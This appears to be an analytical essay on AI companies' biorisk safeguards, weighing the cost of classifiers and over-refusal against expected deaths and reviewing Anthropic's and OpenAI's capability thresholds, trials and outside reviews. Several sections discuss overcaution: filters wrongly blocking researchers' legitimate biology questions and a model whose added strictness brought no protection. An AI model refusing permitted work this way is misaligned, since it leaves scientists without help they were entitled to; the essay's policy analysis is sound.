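Outsiders, including the scientists the restrictions affect, also have trouble judging whether the restrictions are necessary. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a nearly final version of the model to assess for some other dangers, but has disclosed no such review of chemical and biological risks. The restrictions depend on Anthropic's own finding about those risks, which rests largely on subjective evidence.

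### When protection costs too much

Righetti values 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million each. Suppose filters wrongly block 100 million questions from the public every year, at a cost of $1 each in wasted time, and 200,000 professional researchers each lose 20 hours worth $60 an hour. The total is $340 million, so to break even the filters would have to save about 41 lives a year in expectation, or a third of one percent of the extra deaths in Righetti's scenario.

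(These costs are invented, and they leave out delays to medicine. If over-refusal made a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year arrive two weeks late, about 38 people would die, nearly doubling the number of lives the filters had to save that year.)

The same calculation applies to changes in a filter. If a revision like Anthropic's removed 85 percent of the public's cost and none of the researchers', the total would fall from $340 million to $255 million. The original, wider margin would then be justified only if it saved about ten more lives a year than the narrower one. Researchers would bear 94 percent of the remaining cost, so better trusted access could reduce that cost far more than further improvements for the public.

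A filter can therefore be worth having even if some of its strictness is not. Weidener and colleagues may have found an example in Claude Opus 4.7, whose J score was 65 percent lower than its predecessors' although it was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. On their test, the added strictness affected lower-risk work and brought no extra protection. It might still have made the model harder to jailbreak, which they did not measure. If it didn't, Anthropic could have removed it without losing any protection.

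## Safeguards as preparation for stronger models

Strict safeguards that protect nobody today could still be useful if they prepare a company for a more dangerous model. Proponents of this argument can concede that current chatbots barely help attackers. They claim that d, the difference that losing a chatbot's help makes to an attacker's chance of success, will rise as models improve, and that developers need working safeguards before it does.

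### Why start before anyone has proof

A good classifier takes a long time to build. Anthropic had been running biology classifiers for a year when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, yet it needed until 7 August to narrow the new model's filter. A developer that had no classifier when its model became dangerous would have to hold the model back or release it with little protection.

Proof is slow too. By the time the Active Site trial reported its results on the models of mid-2025, developers had released stronger ones.

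Developers also learn from safeguards that work badly. OpenAI used to train its models either to help fully or to refuse outright. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that this suited biology poorly, because a general answer can be safe when a detailed one isn't. The company trained GPT-5 to keep its answers safe rather than to sort users by apparent intent, and found it safer and more helpful than its predecessor. OpenAI now tests new models against jailbreaks that earlier testers found. It also reports strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026.

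In *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that even 99 percent performance would not be enough and that the company needed "near perfection." A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol answered a third of the questions that SecureBio considers dangerous.

How likely does the danger have to be before a filter is worth its cost? If p is the chance that the model is already dangerous, H the yearly harm if it is, e the share of that harm the filter prevents, and C the filter's yearly cost, the filter is worth having when:

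p × e × H > C

Righetti's scenario puts the harm H at about $100 billion, and the invented costs in the previous section put the cost C at $340 million. If the filter prevents 1 percent of the harm, the probability p has to exceed 34 percent to justify using it. If it prevents 5 percent, p has to exceed about 7 percent. On these numbers, a developer shouldn't wait for proof of danger before using the filter, but a bare possibility of danger doesn't justify it either.

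### The thresholds and the first decisions

Developers' policies turn this judgment into capability thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 (for chemical and biological). A model reaches CB-1, the known-weapons threshold, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. It reaches CB-2, the new-weapons threshold, if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

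In 2025 both companies acted on the novice threshold and called it a precaution. Anthropic did so in May, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that rising test scores prompted the decision. Anthropic described the danger as unlikely but severe, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large it was. At the time, it applied the classifiers only to the Opus 4 family.

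OpenAI warned in June that it expected some successors to its o3 model to reach High. In July it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which carries out multistep tasks. This was the first model it rated High, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. In August it treated the slower, reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice to that extent. It did not give the rating to the faster version, which answered most questions. OpenAI first treated one of its fast "Instant" models as High in both biology and cybersecurity in May 2026.

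The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating in the fall of 2025, but this is harder to confirm. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025), OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and keeping the matching safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate, because the addendum covers GPT-5's successor and the Journal may have meant an internal rating or a single version. There is no public evidence that OpenAI abandoned the High rating for its newest models.

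### From precaution to present danger

During 2026 Anthropic's conclusions became much more definite. The entry for April comes from *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the company's assessment.

| Date | Developer | Model | Conclusion about biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Can't rule out significant help to people with basic training |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | High, as a precaution |
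| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably past the known-weapons threshold |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as past the known-weapons threshold; below the new-weapons one, but "much less clear" than before |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (all three versions) | High |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Past the known-weapons threshold; below the new-weapons one, with "some uncertainty" |

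In June, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons, and that it would assume Mythos 5 did unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. It described its analysis as very similar to February's. In September, it stated that Mythos 5.1 has the capability. The September statement looks more like the earlier precaution in firmer language than like a new finding about novices.

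Anthropic did have fresh evidence on new weapons. It paired each of six biologists with an expert in using AI models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan, using Mythos 5, how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

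Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. That is possible, but no team worked without the model, so the non-specialists might have done as well anyway. With only six teams, non-specialists would also take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were random. The graders estimated the 72.5 days without timing anyone doing the work.

In a separate trial, however, five teams of three planned catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Mythos 5 seldom produced ideas that experts considered new. Its plans were overly optimistic, and it sometimes carried on with requests after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace most world-class specialists but could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially raise its chances of success.

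Anthropic therefore restricted biology on Fable 5 even though it had placed the model below the new-weapons threshold. This fits the policy it adopted in February 2026, which, according to *Section 2*, puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks." In August it went further, writing that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else."

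In terms of the formula, that is a claim that d is substantial and that s, the share of blocked attackers who find an equal substitute, is low. It contradicts the criticisms about public information and open-weight models. The argument for filters had changed from a precaution against future models, which would not require this claim, to an assertion that an existing model was already dangerous.

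Anthropic has published little that tests the claim directly. None of the June trials in which people used Mythos 5 for biology included a comparison group with only the internet or a rival's chatbot, though a small chemistry trial had an internet-only group of three people. Anthropic's own testers found that the model mostly recombined published knowledge, so "anywhere else" is unlikely to mean secret facts. It more plausibly means help that is hard to get. Several reviewers said the model gave design advice that "few people could provide on demand."

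The claim also concerns a different group of people than the 2025 decisions did. Anthropic's new evidence is about trained scientists and well-funded teams. The case for safeguards against misuse by novices still rests largely on risks the company can't rule out.

OpenAI has not made an equally strong claim about biology. It continued to treat its models as High through the summer, and in August it gave that rating to the updated models it was rolling out to ChatGPT users, including free users. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High, but doesn't mention a biology rating.

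### Who has checked

Most of this evidence comes from the companies selling the models. Anthropic brought in outside experts, including a team from the consulting firm Deloitte, but it commissioned the tests and decided what to publish. In independent testing before release, SecureBio found that OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks," although people still had to make up for its limited judgment. This supports Anthropic's general point about experts but also suggests that Fable 5 is not the only model that can help them.

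The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1, working from the published evidence, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the new-weapons threshold. But they noted that this conclusion depended on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had judged the model's help with chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. In a task on designing genetic sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had about $50 worth of computing at customer prices. The reviewers estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They worried that Anthropic might be missing a danger rather than exaggerating one. They took the known-weapons finding as given, so their agreement is not evidence for the claim about novices.

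### A precaution with no end

Being unable to rule out that a model would help an attacker is a poor reason for a policy if nothing could ever rule it out. Tests can't prove that a model will never help an attacker. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as intended, does not establish reliability.

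Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have announced that a model it had treated as dangerous in biology turned out not to be, though both have concluded that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5 on new weapons, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity. Companies can also loosen a filter without removing it, as Anthropic did in August.

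By the calculation above, a developer could drop the filter once p fell below the break-even point. A small trial may not lower p that far. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to double a novice's odds of success, which would make it dangerous, or to make no difference, so p starts at 50 percent. The Active Site trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling, so it would find no effect 64 percent of the time if the model doubled the odds and about 95 percent of the time if it made no difference. After such a result, p would fall to 40 percent (0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95)), still above the break-even point of 34 percent.

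If a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling found none, p would fall to about 10 percent, and the developer would have a good reason to remove the filter. Trials can therefore refute the case for this kind of precaution, but they would have to be larger than any yet run in a laboratory. A developer that cites uncertainty but declines to pay for such trials deserves the criticism.

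### What false alarms cost

People who hear repeated warnings may learn to ignore the next one. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that, as a precaution, it would treat ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability. But Semafor's headline was *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), and IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI had "officially classified" the product as a high bio-risk tool. If no attack follows, people who remember the headlines may conclude that the alarm was false.

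That conclusion would be premature. Even if AI had raised the annual chance of an epidemic to the 1 percent in Righetti's scenario, the chance of seeing none between May 2025 and December 2026 would have been about 98 percent. The absence of an attack is therefore almost no evidence about whether the warnings were right, so developers can't cite it as proof that their safeguards work either.

The rating also no longer distinguishes much between models. If a company gives the same rating to its flagship, its cheapest model and its free chatbot, nobody can tell from the rating which one to worry about. One proposal would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, each tied to a particular obstacle that a model has started to remove. A warning level would have suited Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted while it was still below the red line.

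### Practice that open models may waste

Skill at guarding closed models becomes much less useful once people can download an equally capable open model, which by most measures happens a few months after the closed model's release. Pearl is less pessimistic, suggesting that an uncensored equivalent of 2026's most alarming models might be two years away. One way to build such an equivalent is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers.

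Some of what companies learn would still be useful. Fable 5 has classifiers that look for attempts at distillation, so safeguards can slow the copying of a model as well as its misuse. Knowing which biology matters most can help a developer decide what to leave out of an open model's training data, and OpenAI reused an earlier filter this way for gpt-oss. Companies that host open models could run classifiers too. But banning accounts and quickly fixing jailbreaks, which are a large part of what companies have practiced, work only while a company controls the model.

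A developer can also lose control of its model before any open model catches up. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unguarded Mythos 5, for instance by stealing its weights. Better classifiers would not prevent that. Practice with safeguards, like the delay that filters provide, is most valuable if each new generation of models brings new dangers.

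### Warnings that double as advertising

A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release without protection also implies that the model is very powerful. In the same August post, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, which would interest drug companies as much as regulators. A developer that persuades governments its products are dangerous may also gain influence over the rules.

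Commercial pressure also works in the other direction, since customers dislike over-refusal. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium risk," but in April 2025 decided it could release a high-risk one with suitable precautions. OpenAI announced its first High model three months later. Because a High rating no longer prevented OpenAI from selling a model, the company had less to lose by announcing one.

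The thresholds are harder to dismiss as advertising. OpenAI points out that it published its framework in December 2023, well before any model came close to these levels. Anthropic also turned away customers, including the scientists it most wanted to attract, when it launched its best public model with almost all biology blocked.

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to have someone else check a claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suggest giving an independent assessor all the unpublished data behind a decision, answering the assessor's follow-up questions, and letting the assessor publish a conclusion. They cite SecureBio's work on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example. The August claim about Fable 5 would be a good place to start, because a comparison with the internet and rival models could show whether an attacker could get that help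 elsewhere.
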